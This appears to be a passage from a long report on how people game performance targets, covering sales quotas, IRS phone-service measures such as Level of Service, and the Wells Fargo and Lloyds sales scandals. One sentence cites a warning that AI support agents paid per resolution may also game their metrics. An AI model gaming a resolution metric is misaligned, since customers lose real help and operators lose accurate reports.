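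Gaming may also leave total sales unchanged. Salespeople who are just short of quota have a reason to bring deals forward, while those who have already reached it, or have no hope of doing so, have a reason to hold deals back, and the two effects can cancel out. Steenburgh therefore grouped salespeople by how close they were to quota before the final month and compared their sales with their own usual level. On average they sold about $62,000 more than usual in December and about $6,300 less in January. If the January dip came from deals moved forward, those deals would account for about a tenth of the December increase, but the dip could also be chance. He concludes that the bonuses mainly made people work harder, although those furthest behind did not respond.

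This test also needs to allow for customers who prefer to buy in December. Steenburgh did this with the sales of independent dealers, whose pay gave them no reason to favour the end of a quarter. Their sales also peaked in December and dropped in January. He suggests that many customers buy when their own budgets require it, which would leave salespeople little room to change the timing of deals.

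His evidence would miss a deal brought forward from March, because it would not lower January's sales. The data also cover revenue but not discounts, so they can't show whether salespeople cut prices to meet a quota. But the difference from Larkin's findings may also reflect a real difference in how the salespeople behaved. The software vendor's salespeople negotiated discounts averaging over 30% on very large contracts, so they had more to offer a customer in exchange for signing early.

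Some jobs give staff almost no chance to move sales from one month to another. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, studied 103 Chinese menswear shops, where customers walk in and usually buy something the same day. Each shop's staff earned a higher commission rate once the shop's monthly sales reached a target, and higher rates again at 1.3 and 1.6 times the target. Each staff member also got a bonus of about 3.5% of monthly pay when the shop reached the target.

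If a threshold was within reach on the last day of the month, sales that day were higher on average, and the month's total often ended up close to the threshold. Kuhn and Yu argue that the teams were working towards it as a shared goal. The clustering was surprising at the two higher thresholds, which raised the commission rate but carried no bonus. Standard theory predicts that few teams will finish close to such a threshold, because if it is worth working hard enough to reach it, it is worth working harder still at the higher rate. Clustering at a threshold is therefore weak evidence of gaming unless staff could move sales into or out of the month.

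The company set each shop's monthly targets for 2016 at its sales in the same month of 2015, but announced this only after 2015 was over. If staff had known earlier, they would have had a reason to hold back sales in 2015 to get easier targets.

Shorter quota periods may help salespeople who have given up because they are too far behind. McCombs School of Business' *For Sales Quota Periods, One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes research in which weak salespeople sold more and the strongest sold slightly less after a company shortened its quota period.

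### Car dealers and sales managers

Extra effort can itself do harm. American car manufacturers commonly pay dealers large bonuses for reaching monthly sales targets. In *Product Sales Incentive Spillovers to the Lending Market*, Jansen, Pierce and colleagues (2024) examine this practice using records of subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, from more than 3,500 dealerships. They find high default rates on new-car loans made at the end of the month, when dealers are trying hardest to reach their targets. The manufacturer's records would show only that a dealer had sold a car. The harm falls on a borrower who can't keep up the payments, and the default appears months later in a lender's accounts.

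In *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025) randomly assigned some of 294 dealerships to receive their bonuses in advance and return the money if they missed their targets. The other dealerships were paid afterwards, as usual. The idea was that people would work harder to avoid losing money than to gain it. According to Olin Business School's *Research reveals claw-back bonus schemes can lead to big losses* (2024), the trial covered $66 million in bonuses, and prepayment led to lower total sales.

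The loss came from the group of car models with the smaller of two bonuses. That would make sense if dealers neglected those models to protect the larger bonus on the others, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder neglects detail. Pierce and colleagues say that prepayment can increase the incentive for gaming, but they describe their estimates as somewhat imprecise. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the dealerships differed much beforehand, an advantage over the studies that rely on records alone.

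Managers can game targets through their staff. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used sales-pay records from 244 companies to study managers who had quotas of their own. A manager who is close to meeting their own quota has a personal reason to lower a weak salesperson's quota, and to keep that person on, since even a few more sales may be enough for the manager to reach the target. Managers who are not close have less to gain. Benson estimates that managers' own quotas explain 13% to 15% of the decisions to keep weak salespeople or adjust their quotas. Goodhart described the same problem with authorities who want to be seen to hit their own target.

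### Gaming that leaves no trace

These methods detect gaming only if it changes something that a company or lender records, such as a price or a later month's sales. *How Salespeople Game the System* (Gardner, Wong and Butler, 2025) draws on interviews with people in several industries and identifies eight common kinds of gaming, including falsified data and fake customers. A sale to a fake customer can look like any other until somebody notices that the customer never paid. In the bank sales scandals, staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for, and the banks initially counted these as sales.

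Steenburgh's test would have counted invented sales as effort. If salespeople made up orders in December and nobody cancelled them, December's figures would rise and January's would not fall. There is no sign that this happened at the office-equipment company, where customers had to accept and pay for machines. The test would be much less reliable for a product that customers might not notice they had bought.

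A comparison between groups also misses anything that both groups do to the same extent. Two salespeople on different commission rates might mislead customers equally often, either because their managers encourage it or because everyone in the trade does it. Their records would then differ only in the discounts they gave.

Records also stop when a worker leaves. In the Dutch call centre, about two-thirds of the workers left before the study ended, and 139 of the 388 had gone before the bonus began. When Clemens and Sauermann included only workers observed both before and after the change, the estimated improvement among skilled workers was similar, but chance became a more plausible explanation. Records can show that someone left, but not whether the person disliked the new bonus or had already planned to go.

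None of these studies examines pay based on activity metrics, which would be harder to study using company records. A salesperson who makes thirty calls but logs fifty has the same log entry as a colleague who made all fifty. If the phone system keeps its own count, that would reveal the false entry, but it wouldn't show whether the calls went to likely customers or to a friend's voicemail.

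## Official findings and surveys on customer-service measures

A resolution rate, like a salesperson's call log, depends on who records it. It also depends on which calls the manager includes and how long the call centre waits for a repeat call before counting a problem as solved.

Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls in a month and counts 700 of them as resolved, a rate of 70%. The manager wants 80%, and can get there in at least three ways:

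| Change | Counted as resolved | Calls included | Rate | Problems really solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 1,000 | 70% | 700 |
| Staff solve 100 more problems | 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 800 |
| A shorter call-back window hides 100 repeat calls | 800 | 1,000 | 80% | 700 |
| The centre leaves out 125 unresolved calls that staff transferred | 700 | 875 | 80% | 700 |

Customers benefit only when the centre solves more problems, but a manager who shortened the window and left out the transfers would report 800 out of 875, or 91%, without solving any more.

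Both tricks are easy to spot if the centre publishes its counts as well as the percentage. The fall from 1,000 calls to 875 would be obvious, and the hidden repeat calls would still be in the phone records, so an auditor could recalculate the rate with the old window. Deciding which exclusions are fair is harder. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), is developing its own resolution measure. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reports in *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) that IRS staff transferred about a third of calls at least once without resolving them. Some of those callers needed an interpreter, or had reached a screener whose job is to pass them on. If such transfers counted as failures, staff would have a reason to hold on to callers they can't help. But staff could raise their resolution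 rate by passing on difficult calls if the measure excluded every transfer.

Asking customers whether their problem was solved avoids relying on the worker's word. Research by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office inside the IRS that represents taxpayers, found that almost 40% of people who rang the IRS felt that one call had not fully resolved their problem. But a customer can be satisfied with a wrong answer or unhappy with a correct one, and it may take months to find out whether an answer about tax was correct.

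Very little rigorous evidence shows what happens when a company sets a resolution target. In a good test, researchers would set the target at randomly chosen call centres, then ring a sample of customers from centres with and without it weeks later to ask whether their problems had stayed solved. The available evidence is mostly official reports, surveys of managers and trade advice, and none of it makes that comparison. Official reports and scandals can show how a measure goes wrong but not how often, because auditors tend to look where people complain and seldom investigate call centres whose targets worked.

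### Which calls count at the IRS

The best-documented official case concerns whether people can reach staff, rather than whether their problems are resolved. For more than 20 years the IRS has used a measure called Level of Service, intended to show how often people who want to speak to a member of staff manage to do so. The Treasury Secretary set a goal of 85% for the 2023 filing season, the months from January to mid-April when most people send in their tax returns, and again for 2024. The IRS reported 87% and then 88%. The agency stood to gain public credit. It announced the 2024 result on 15 April, and the next day its Commissioner told a Senate committee that it had beaten the goal.

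The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Fiscal Year 2025 Objectives Report to Congress* (2024) argues that the IRS should replace the measure. The 88% covers only the agency's main phone lines, and on those lines only the calls that the phone system placed in a queue for staff. It leaves out calls that the system sent to a recording and callers who hung up before they reached a queue. The share of calls that staff answered in the 2024 season depends heavily on what one divides by:

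| Calls included | Calls, in millions | Answered by staff, in millions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lines, calls sent to staff | 10.3 | 9.0 | 88% |
| All staffed lines, calls sent to staff | about 19.7 | 12.4 | 63% |
| Main lines, all calls | 28 | 9.0 | 32% |
| All lines, all calls | 40 | 12.4 | 31% |

The lowest figures are misleading too. The refund hotline, one of the main lines, received 8.3 million calls. The system sent 99% of them to automated answers, presumably because staff could see no more about a refund than the taxpayer could see online. Many of those callers may have got what they wanted. Staff answered about 45% of calls to the other main lines. Repeated attempts also lower the figures, because someone who gets through on the fourth try adds three unanswered calls to the total.

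The headline figure of 88% leaves out two phone lines used by some of the people who most needed help. One line, for people whose returns the IRS had held back on suspicion of identity theft, received about 3 million calls, and staff answered 16% of them. The other, for people who had received a collection notice, received 2.1 million calls, and staff answered 19%. The Taxpayer Advocate Service points out that a caller facing eviction because the IRS has seized her income should come before one who wants a copy of a document, but the agency raises its score by answering the second.

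The reported waiting time has a similar gap. The IRS said callers to its main lines waited three minutes on average, but TIGTA explains that when staff transfer a caller to another queue, the IRS counts the new wait as a separate service. Suppose every queue takes three minutes and staff transfer a third of callers once. The reported average would be three minutes, but callers would wait four minutes on average. Waits on the other lines averaged 17 to 19 minutes. TIGTA took all these figures from IRS reports and couldn't check them against the raw phone data, so it rates their reliability as undetermined.

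### A line that moved

The clearest example of changing the denominator was on a much larger scale than leaving out 125 transferred calls. The IRS's main lines used to include one for people arranging to pay tax debts, which received 10.4 million calls in the 2016 fiscal year and lowered the average. In 2017, the IRS reclassified it as a tax collection line. Level of Service on the remaining main lines was 77% that year, up from 53% for the old group, while service on the reclassified line worsened by two points.

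The Taxpayer Advocate Service presents this as an example of how the IRS can make service seem better than it is. Reclassifying the line could alone explain the whole rise from 53% to 77% if, for example, the line had taken half of the calls in the measure and staff had answered 29% of them, since the average of 29 and 77 is 53. If the line had taken a smaller share of the calls, or staff had answered a larger share of its calls, something else must have caused part of the rise.

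The change may also have had an administrative reason. In a written reply quoted by CPA Practice Advisor (2025), the IRS explains that one part of its budget pays for the main lines and other parts pay for collection lines. A measure designed for that first part of the budget would reasonably exclude lines it doesn't fund. So the evidence shows that the figure became misleading, but not that anyone moved the line in order to mislead, which gaming requires.

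### Staff on the phones, letters in the pile

The more serious charge is that the target made other services worse. The people who answer the main lines also handle taxpayers' letters and amended returns, and they can't do both at once. This is close to Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker who divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, except that here managers decide how to divide the hours.

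The IRS needs enough staff on the phones to answer 85% of calls at busy times, so many of them sit waiting in quiet periods. They spent 34% of their phone hours waiting for a call in the 2023 season (1.27 million of 3.73 million hours) and 29% in 2024 (1.1 million hours). At the end of the 2024 season, 66% of the 6.8 million letters and cases in the main department's inventory were overdue, up from 61% a year earlier. Victims of identity theft were waiting more than 22 months for the IRS to resolve their cases. The Taxpayer Advocate Service argues that putting phones ahead of letters is partly self-defeating, because people whose letters go unanswered call to ask what happened.

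Some of those idle hours would exist under any sensible policy, because calls arrive unevenly and a call centre whose staff are never idle keeps its callers waiting. Idle phone hours also fell between the two seasons while the share of overdue letters rose, so idle time alone doesn't explain the change. The agency was still recovering from the pandemic, when its paper backlog had exceeded 35 million items. Working out how much of the delay the target caused would require knowing how managers would have divided the same staff without it. But over a million hours is a lot of time to lose, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service says that the IRS can't easily switch people between the two jobs, so staff waiting for calls weren't working through letters.

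The goal also applied only to the filing season. In the 2023 fiscal year, Level of Service on the main lines averaged about 40% over the other eight and a half months. In 2024 it ranged from 92% in January to 48% in June. This gap is not necessarily a distortion, since most people need help in the filing season and the IRS borrows staff from other work to cover it. But someone who calls in June may have heard the January figure.

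Phone service did improve after the 2022 season, when the IRS reported a Level of Service of 15% and an average wait of 28 minutes. The IRS then hired about 5,000 more phone staff, and they answered 3.2 million more calls in the 2024 fiscal year than in the previous one. The Taxpayer Advocate Service calls the shorter wait a huge improvement. Most callers to the main lines were better off than in 2022, regardless of how well the percentage measures service.

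### An answered call can still go wrong

Later checks suggest that the IRS often answered calls without giving callers the help they needed. According to the National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service*, TIGTA listened to 200 calls from the 2025 season and found critical shortcomings in 52 of them. It estimated that about a million callers to the major lines had not received good service. The IRS accepted all the recommendations in TIGTA's resulting audit, *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), including retraining staff and looking for recurring problems.

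In a separate exercise, government evaluators called the IRS themselves. FEDweek reports that about 15% of their calls (128) dropped or disconnected, and that the agency had no system for recording why. The IRS later said it can't reliably determine with its technology whether the caller, the employee or a fault ended a conversation. A call that drops after someone has picked up has presumably already counted as answered. An employee could therefore hang up on difficult callers without lowering Level of Service, and managers would probably not find out unless somebody complained. These findings don't show that employees deliberately do this.

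### What the IRS said, and what it changed

TIGTA had raised the problem in 2019, when it recommended a broader measure called Level of Access and asked the IRS either to include all its phone lines in Level of Service or to say plainly that it didn't. Management agreed at the time. But according to the 2025 audit, the IRS declined to develop the broader measure, and it didn't start describing Level of Service as covering its "main" lines until the 2024 fiscal year.

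In its 2025 audit, TIGTA asked the IRS to publicise the figures and waiting times for all staffed lines throughout the year. The IRS refused both requests. It said that Level of Service doesn't measure what callers experience, and that waiting times for over a hundred lines would confuse the public and take too much work to keep up to date. TIGTA answered that the agency's operations centre already tracks these figures. The IRS's first reason is close to what its critics had been saying for years, and it applies equally to the version of Level of Service that the IRS advertises, which is the most flattering one.

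The IRS argues more convincingly that it can't change Level of Service on its own, because the White House budget office and the Treasury choose the measures that go into its budget. But as TIGTA notes, the IRS can still publish other measures alongside it.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes a newer formula for the measure, which adds calls completed by automated systems to both the numerator and the denominator. Adding the same number to both raises any rate below 100%. Across all lines in the 2024 season, staff answered 12.4 million of the roughly 19.7 million calls sent to them, or 63%. Adding the 7.9 million calls that the system sent for automated responses raises the rate to 74% (20.3 of 27.6 million) without any change in service. The 74% is only a rough figure, because the old formula already counted some recorded messages and the new one also leaves out busy signals and some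 disconnected calls.

Counting automated calls isn't wrong in itself. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Improving IRS Telephone Service* also recommends it, but with all attempted calls as the denominator. On the same rough numbers, that gives 20.3 million out of 39.9 million, or 51%. The difference between 74% and 51% comes entirely from callers who dropped out before reaching a queue or whose calls failed in some other way.

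The choice matters more now that staff answer a smaller share of calls. In the 2026 season, IRS staff answered 9.9 million of 48.1 million calls, or 21%, and the average wait was 14 minutes. CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season* gives 25% and eight minutes for the year before. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Taxpayer Advocate Releases Fiscal Year 2026 Objectives Report to Congress* puts that earlier season's share at 32% and the official Level of Service at 87%. If automated systems take over calls that staff used to answer, a rate that counts both can hold steady or rise even if the systems don't solve callers' problems.

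In January 2026 the IRS replaced Level of Service on its main lines with an "Assistor Service Rate", which adds live chats. It also scheduled a broader "Customer Response Rate" for October 2026, which adds letters and other paper cases. In replies included in the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the IRS says the broader rate will give the percentage of inquiries resolved. But the formula adds up calls answered, chats answered and cases closed, so it would count a call as resolved as soon as someone picked up. The Taxpayer Advocate Service welcomes the new rate on the condition that it also measures whether the person's problem was solved.

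Including letters addresses the main complaint about Level of Service, since neglecting them would now lower the figure, but it may not be enough. Suppose an hour's work can answer four calls or close one identity-theft case, and each counts once. Managers who want a higher rate would still have reason to spend the hour on calls, and the total would not show which kind of work was being neglected.

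### How managers weigh speed against quality

The IRS is unusual in having two watchdogs that publish its figures. For ordinary call centres, researchers mostly have to ask the managers. In 2010, Banks and Roodt surveyed 111 South African call-centre managers from more than 44 organisations for *The efficiency and quality dilemma*. Of these managers, 77.6% said customers mattered most in their centre, ahead of statistics and staff. When monitoring calls, 75.5% said they mainly checked the quality of the conversation rather than its length or the number of calls taken.

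However, two-thirds of the centres had display boards for staff, and only 12.3% of those boards showed anything about quality. The rest showed figures such as the number of callers waiting. When asked how they judged the quality of service, 48.9% of managers chose compliance with the company's procedures and 35.6% chose politeness. That leaves at most 15.5% who put something else first, such as whether the customer's problem was solved.

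Banks and Roodt conclude that efficiency measures drive what managers do. The display boards are weaker evidence for this than they appear. Staff use the boards to decide what to do in the next few minutes, and quality, unlike queue length, does not change by the minute. A short queue is also part of good service, as Banks and Roodt acknowledge. The answers about procedures and politeness seem to be stronger evidence, because a polite employee can follow every procedure and still leave the customer without broadband. However, a company may have written its procedures so that following them solves the problem.

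The survey relied on managers' own accounts of their priorities, and few managers would tell a researcher that customers come last. The managers came from client lists, a conference and a trade newsletter, so they may not be typical. Nobody compared their answers with what happened to their customers.

Banks and Roodt review research that suggests why call centres might prioritise speed even when managers prefer quality. In an Australian study, managers said they would prefer customer service as their main indicator, but paid more attention to quantities because the company required it. In another study, staff in focus groups favoured productivity targets because they saw those targets more often and their job security depended on them. The IRS is in a similar position because it has to report a measure that someone else chose.

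### Trade advice on handling time

Consultants have been warning against handling-time targets for years. ICMI's *Call Center Metrics That Can Hurt Service*, a 2012 column in a trade publication, recommends using handling time only to plan staffing and judging individuals on first-call resolution. It cites an average first-call resolution rate of 68% across call centres. That figure doesn't support the advice, because it isn't a comparison of centres with and without handling-time targets. Some of the other 32% of problems may have been impossible to solve in one call.

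The column includes an anecdote about technical support staff whose managers judged them on how quickly they closed tickets, the records of customers' problems. Staff closed tickets before checking that the problem was solved, then opened new ones when customers called back. If a fault takes nine days to fix, someone who closes the ticket every three days records three tickets averaging three days each, and appears three times as fast and three times as productive as a colleague who kept one ticket open. This is one writer's story about one unnamed centre, but the arithmetic would work anywhere staff can decide when a problem counts as new.

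Carter (2026), in *Your WEM Strategy Isn’t Improving Engagement*, recommends pairing each measure with another that would expose gaming, such as handling time with repeat calls. She also suggests keeping some measures only for diagnosis, with no reward attached, and asking how someone could meet each target without helping the customer. She extends her warning about gaming to AI support agents, whose suppliers sometimes charge per resolution. Her suggestions are sensible, and the use of unrewarded measures follows directly from Goodhart's law, but she offers no data showing that centres which follow the advice serve customers better.

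ICMI's column proposes replacing closing speed with customer surveys, a popular remedy in the trade, but the Dutch call centre's bonus for survey scores didn't measurably raise the average score. A bonus for problems that stay solved might have worked better or worse.

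## Official findings on sales targets and activity counts

Two bank scandals left unusually detailed evidence about sales targets, because investigators could read staff files and managers' emails as well as sales figures. In the larger case, staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The other case led to a fine for two British banks in the Lloyds group, where salespeople could lose almost a quarter of their salary for missing targets.

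The main documents on Wells Fargo are not equally strong evidence. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, fined the bank in September 2016, but the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings in the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016). Four of the bank's directors then oversaw an inquiry by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which led to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls that inquiry only nominally independent. The directors published their report two weeks before a shareholders' meeting, and a leading voting adviser had recommended votes against all four. The report's account of what the board knew therefore needs the most caution. But in 2020 the bank admitted much the same facts about its branches in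 the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, as part of a $3 billion settlement.

### Products per household

Wells Fargo's strategy was to sell more products to the customers it already had. It tracked this with a "cross-sell metric", the number of accounts and other products per customer household, which stood at 6.16 at the end of 2013. The goal was for customers to use more of the bank's services. But the metric also included unused products until the bank closed them. It usually closed an empty savings account within 90 days, but an unused debit card could stay in the count for up to four years.

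The bank published the metric for investors and presented its growth as proof that the strategy was working. In 2013 the metric rose by 0.11 to what the bank called a record. According to the Department of Justice agreement, 0.04 of that rise came from adding accounts for sending money abroad to the count, and the rest came from products that had been inactive for at least a year.

Executives set sales goals for regions, branches and individual bankers based on the growth they wanted. People in the bank called these "50/50" plans because executives expected only half the regions to meet them. Staff could check their progress on a scorecard updated daily, and some managers phoned branches several times a day to ask about sales.

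Each year's goal also built on the previous year's sales, including accounts that customers never used. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products, 200 of them unwanted, and its next goal is 1,050. If customers still want only 800, staff must sell 250 unwanted products to meet the goal.

Every January, Wells Fargo set higher daily goals in a sales campaign. Some bankers held back December accounts until January, much as salespeople on commission move deals across a deadline. The Wells Fargo report also shows that in every year from 2008, customers put money into a smaller share of new accounts in January than in an average month. This is fairly good evidence that higher goals lowered the quality of sales, because it compares the same branches at different times of year, although customers may also have had less money to deposit after Christmas.

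### How staff opened the accounts

Some bankers forged signatures and used existing customers' details to open accounts or order cards. Others persuaded people to accept accounts they didn't need. Five relatives of one branch manager had 81 accounts between them, including 24 in the name of a teenage daughter.

The bank tried to protect quality by giving credit only for products that showed signs of use. Bankers found ways to produce the signs:

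| What the bank required | What some bankers did |
|---|---|
| A minimum deposit in a new account, $100 in one case | Moved the customer's own money into it from another account |
| A PIN on a debit card, before the customer could have an online banking profile | Made up a PIN |
| A payment from a new bill-payment service | Asked the customer to make a token payment |
| A good score in a customer survey | Entered a false phone number so that nobody could ask the customer |

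The bank usually checked quality by the share of new accounts that customers had funded, and this share became a target too. The head of the Arizona branches told a manager to stay above the minimum of 87.5%, and warned of the "opportunity costs" of having every account funded. In another case, a branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 customers' phone numbers to keep those customers out of the survey. Workers at the Dutch call centre had no such control over whom the company surveyed.

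### How many accounts

In 2016 the bank's own analysis identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers might not have authorised, about 2.1 million in total. The CFPB found only that staff had opened "hundreds of thousands" of unauthorised deposit accounts and applied for "tens of thousands" of credit cards. In 2020 the bank admitted opening millions of unauthorised or fraudulent accounts and products.

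These figures measure different things. The 2.1 million covers May 2011 to July 2015 and includes accounts that only looked suspicious, such as a savings account where a customer might have deposited the minimum and then forgotten about it. The 2020 admission covers 2002 to 2016 and concerns accounts that were actually unauthorised or fraudulent, but it gives only a round number.

About 85,000 of the suspect deposit accounts had incurred fees totalling roughly $2 million, or $24 each. Until 2015 many managers wrongly believed that the practices did not harm customers, partly because they looked only for financial losses. The bank had also misused people's personal information and damaged some customers' credit ratings.

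The documents also seem to differ on how much this distorted the cross-sell metric. When consultants for the board's inquiry removed the empty accounts and the 2.1 million suspect ones, the metric fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter, less than 1%. The Department of Justice agreement describes the inflation from unused and unauthorised products as substantial. Both could be right. The consultants didn't remove every unused debit card, and debit cards were the largest category in the metric. Even 0.04 matters to investors looking at growth, since the metric rose by only 0.11 in its record year.

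### What managers knew

Managers had warnings long before the scandal became public. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of sales gaming had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches and later the whole division, wrote that same year that relying on one metric was likely to produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". She later declined, on legal advice, to speak to the board's investigators.

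By 2012 regional leaders regularly objected that the goals were too high and led to misconduct. Senior executives tended to treat these objections as bargaining for easier goals. They called unwanted accounts "slippage", which they considered a normal part of retail business, and feared that stricter rules would also reduce useful sales. According to several witnesses, the executive in charge of the goals thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one.

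The cross-sell metric also put pressure on executives. In 2012, when the division's risk officer asked why the division's head was making a plan that nobody could achieve, a colleague replied that the head was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

The bank dismissed about 1% of the division's staff each year for sales misconduct. The chief executive and other leaders took this as good news because it seemed to show that 99% were honest. But the figure included only employees the bank had caught, and they were different people each year.

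### Dropping the goals

On 13 September 2016, five days after its settlements with regulators, Wells Fargo announced that it would end product sales goals for its branches. In January 2017 it introduced a pay plan based on customer service. Bankers then had much less to gain from a false sale. According to the Department of Justice agreement, the misconduct it covers ended in 2016.

The effect of this change is hard to isolate because the bank made many others. It replaced senior managers and moved risk staff out of the divisions they supervised. It also began emailing customers shortly after someone opened an account in their name, which works like the fundraising company's calls to donors. The end of the misconduct also doesn't show how much the bank lost in sales that customers would have welcomed.

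The bank lowered its sales goals modestly for 2013 and again for 2014, but most staff still could not meet them.

| | April–June 2007 | October–December 2013 | January–March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegations of sales misconduct | 288 | 1,469 | 958 |
| Resulting dismissals and resignations | 61 | 447 | 162 |

The share of new accounts that customers funded also recovered, from below 80% in 2012 to above 95% by 2016. This share became part of bankers' bonus plans in 2013, so they had more reason to fake deposits. But the number of suspected fake deposits fell from late 2013 until the count ended in July 2015, which suggests the recovery was mostly real.

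The fall in allegations can't be credited entirely to lower goals, because the bank was also monitoring sales more closely and a newspaper investigation in late 2013 had made staff aware that they might be caught. More monitoring would normally uncover more cases, so the fall probably reflects less misconduct, but fear of detection could have reduced misconduct as much as easier goals did.

### Lloyds and the fear of losing a grade

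In December 2013 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Lloyds TSB Bank and Bank of Scotland a total of £28 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2013) concerns weak controls between January 2010 and March 2012 over the pay of branch advisers, who sold investments and insurance such as life cover. Advisers earned points for each sale, and these points determined their bonus and salary grade.

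At Halifax, one of Bank of Scotland's brands, a typical middle-grade adviser in early 2011 earned £2,833 a month before tax. The effects of hitting or missing the target were as follows:

| Result | Change in monthly pay |
|---|---|
| 95% of target | No bonus |
| 96% of target | £170 more |
| 100% of target | £850 more |
| 102% of target | £907 more |
| Demotion by one grade | £667 less, for at least nine months |
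| Demotion by two grades | £1,000 less, for at least nine months |

The bank could demote an adviser who consistently fell short of 90% of the target over nine months. Dropping one grade cut an adviser's salary by at least £6,000, about as much as seven monthly bonuses for reaching 100% of the target. A demoted adviser also had a lower target, so bonuses might make up some of the loss. In 2011 Halifax demoted 145 advisers, roughly 18%, and promoted 12.

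After the regulator's visit, the bank reviewed 31 Halifax advisers who had been at risk of demotion in May 2011 but had sold enough in June to escape it. It found problems with four, including advisers who had sold policies to themselves, relatives or branch staff, and advisers who had recorded several sales on one day in the last week of the quarter. In the worst case, an adviser had sold himself and his wife insurance that he apparently couldn't afford. He also owed the bank almost £5,000 in bonuses it had paid him in advance.

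The other 27 may have worked harder or had a lucky month. Anyone picked out for poor sales in May is likely to do somewhat better in June, for the same reason that a call centre's worst performers tend to improve. Without a similar review of advisers who were in no danger of demotion, it isn't clear whether four out of 31 is an unusually high rate of problems.

Advisers could also earn points by selling more insurance than a customer needed. At Lloyds TSB, points for life cover rose in proportion to the length of the policy. A policy costing £420 a year earned 630 points if it lasted ten years, so it would earn 1,260 if it lasted twenty.

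The banks checked the quality of sales, but their checks were easy to pass. Until July 2011 Lloyds TSB assumed that every sale it hadn't checked by hand was suitable. If an adviser made 100 sales and the bank checked two and found both unsuitable, the adviser scored 98%. Over the whole period, 229 Lloyds TSB advisers received a bonus at least once when every sale the bank had checked was unsuitable or potentially so. The bank checked so few sales that in many of these cases it may have checked only one.

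Lloyds TSB removed an earlier, harsher version of its demotion rule in 2004, after discussions with the regulator about treating customers fairly. It brought automatic demotion back in January 2011 without considering why it had dropped the earlier rule. A harmful incentive may return if the managers who remember why it was removed leave and their successors still want more sales.

### Reward or fear?

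Fear seems to have mattered more than the bonus at Wells Fargo. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could receive $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could receive $800. Over about 60 working days, the extra $550 required about 240 more sales, so each additional sale paid a little over $2. That is a small reward for forging a signature, though bankers could also earn bonuses for profit and customer experience.

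The Wells Fargo report draws on a review of 1,341 files on employees who had been dismissed or had resigned. Employees often blamed pressure to meet goals and seldom mentioned bonuses. The files weren't a random sample, and people accused of fraud have good reason to say they acted under pressure rather than for money. The CFPB attributes the misconduct to both the goals and the financial rewards. Many staff believed they could lose their jobs for missing goals. Witnesses confirmed that this sometimes happened, but the investigators couldn't establish how often.

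Neither case fully separates the desire for money from the fear of dismissal or demotion. After 2010 Wells Fargo used sales figures for both bonuses and performance ratings, so a false sale could increase a banker's pay and protect their job. The Halifax adviser who insured himself faced both demotion and a debt to the bank. A test could separate the two motives by changing only the bonus at some branches and only the risk of dismissal at others.

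The evidence suggests that cutting bonuses alone may do little. A bank could abolish them and still rank its staff every day and dismiss those at the bottom. In the word-game experiment, participants appeared to lie more often when they had an unpaid target than when they had no target, even though nobody's job was at stake.

### How common was it?

Wells Fargo referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016 and dismissed over 5,300. The division employed about 100,000 people (1% was about 1,000). At least 30% left each year, so if the bank replaced them, about 250,000 people worked there over five years. By this rough estimate, the bank referred about one in eleven for investigation and dismissed about one in fifty.

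The true share of staff who cheated could be higher than one in eleven, because the bank didn't catch everyone, or lower, because some of those it investigated were innocent. Regulators investigated these banks because something had gone wrong, so staff elsewhere may behave quite differently.

In 2012 the predecessor of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed sales incentives across the retail market and found poor practices at several kinds of firm, including some of the country's largest financial institutions. According to the FCA, its predecessor referred only Lloyds for enforcement. The review suggests that risky pay schemes were common, but it doesn't show how many of the people working under them misled customers.

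The two cases establish that staff sometimes invent sales to meet a target, and they show in detail how. They are much less useful for predicting what share of staff would do so at another company.

### Why firms count calls and visits

Invented accounts inflate a measure of results. Managers also rely on activity metrics, which count only effort, partly because sales depend so much on luck.

Suppose one call in 250 leads to a sale. A salesperson who makes 1,000 calls a month will average four sales, but luck will typically move that up or down by about two. A colleague who makes 1,250 equally good calls will average five. The difference in calls is obvious after a month, but the difference in sales would take about three years to reach twice its typical swing from luck.

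Luck also makes inflated call counts hard to detect. If someone makes 800 calls a month but logs 1,000, their sales will average 3.2 a month instead of 4. By the same standard, a manager would need about 20 months of sales to be reasonably sure something was wrong.

There are two ways to raise an activity count without helping the company. Someone can record activity that never happened, or do something real that has little chance of leading to a sale.

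| Activity | False record | Real but nearly useless | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | Logging a call that nobody made | Ringing numbers that never answer | The phone system's record of each call's length |
| Emails | Writing to an invented customer | Sending one message to a huge list | Replies from real customers |
| Visits | Entering a visit that didn't happen | Dropping in on a friend who never buys | Asking the customer |
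| Meetings | Booking one under a made-up name | Meeting people who have no budget | Whether the customer agrees to a second meeting |

Most of these checks are better at catching false records than useless work.

### Falsified activity at Wells Fargo

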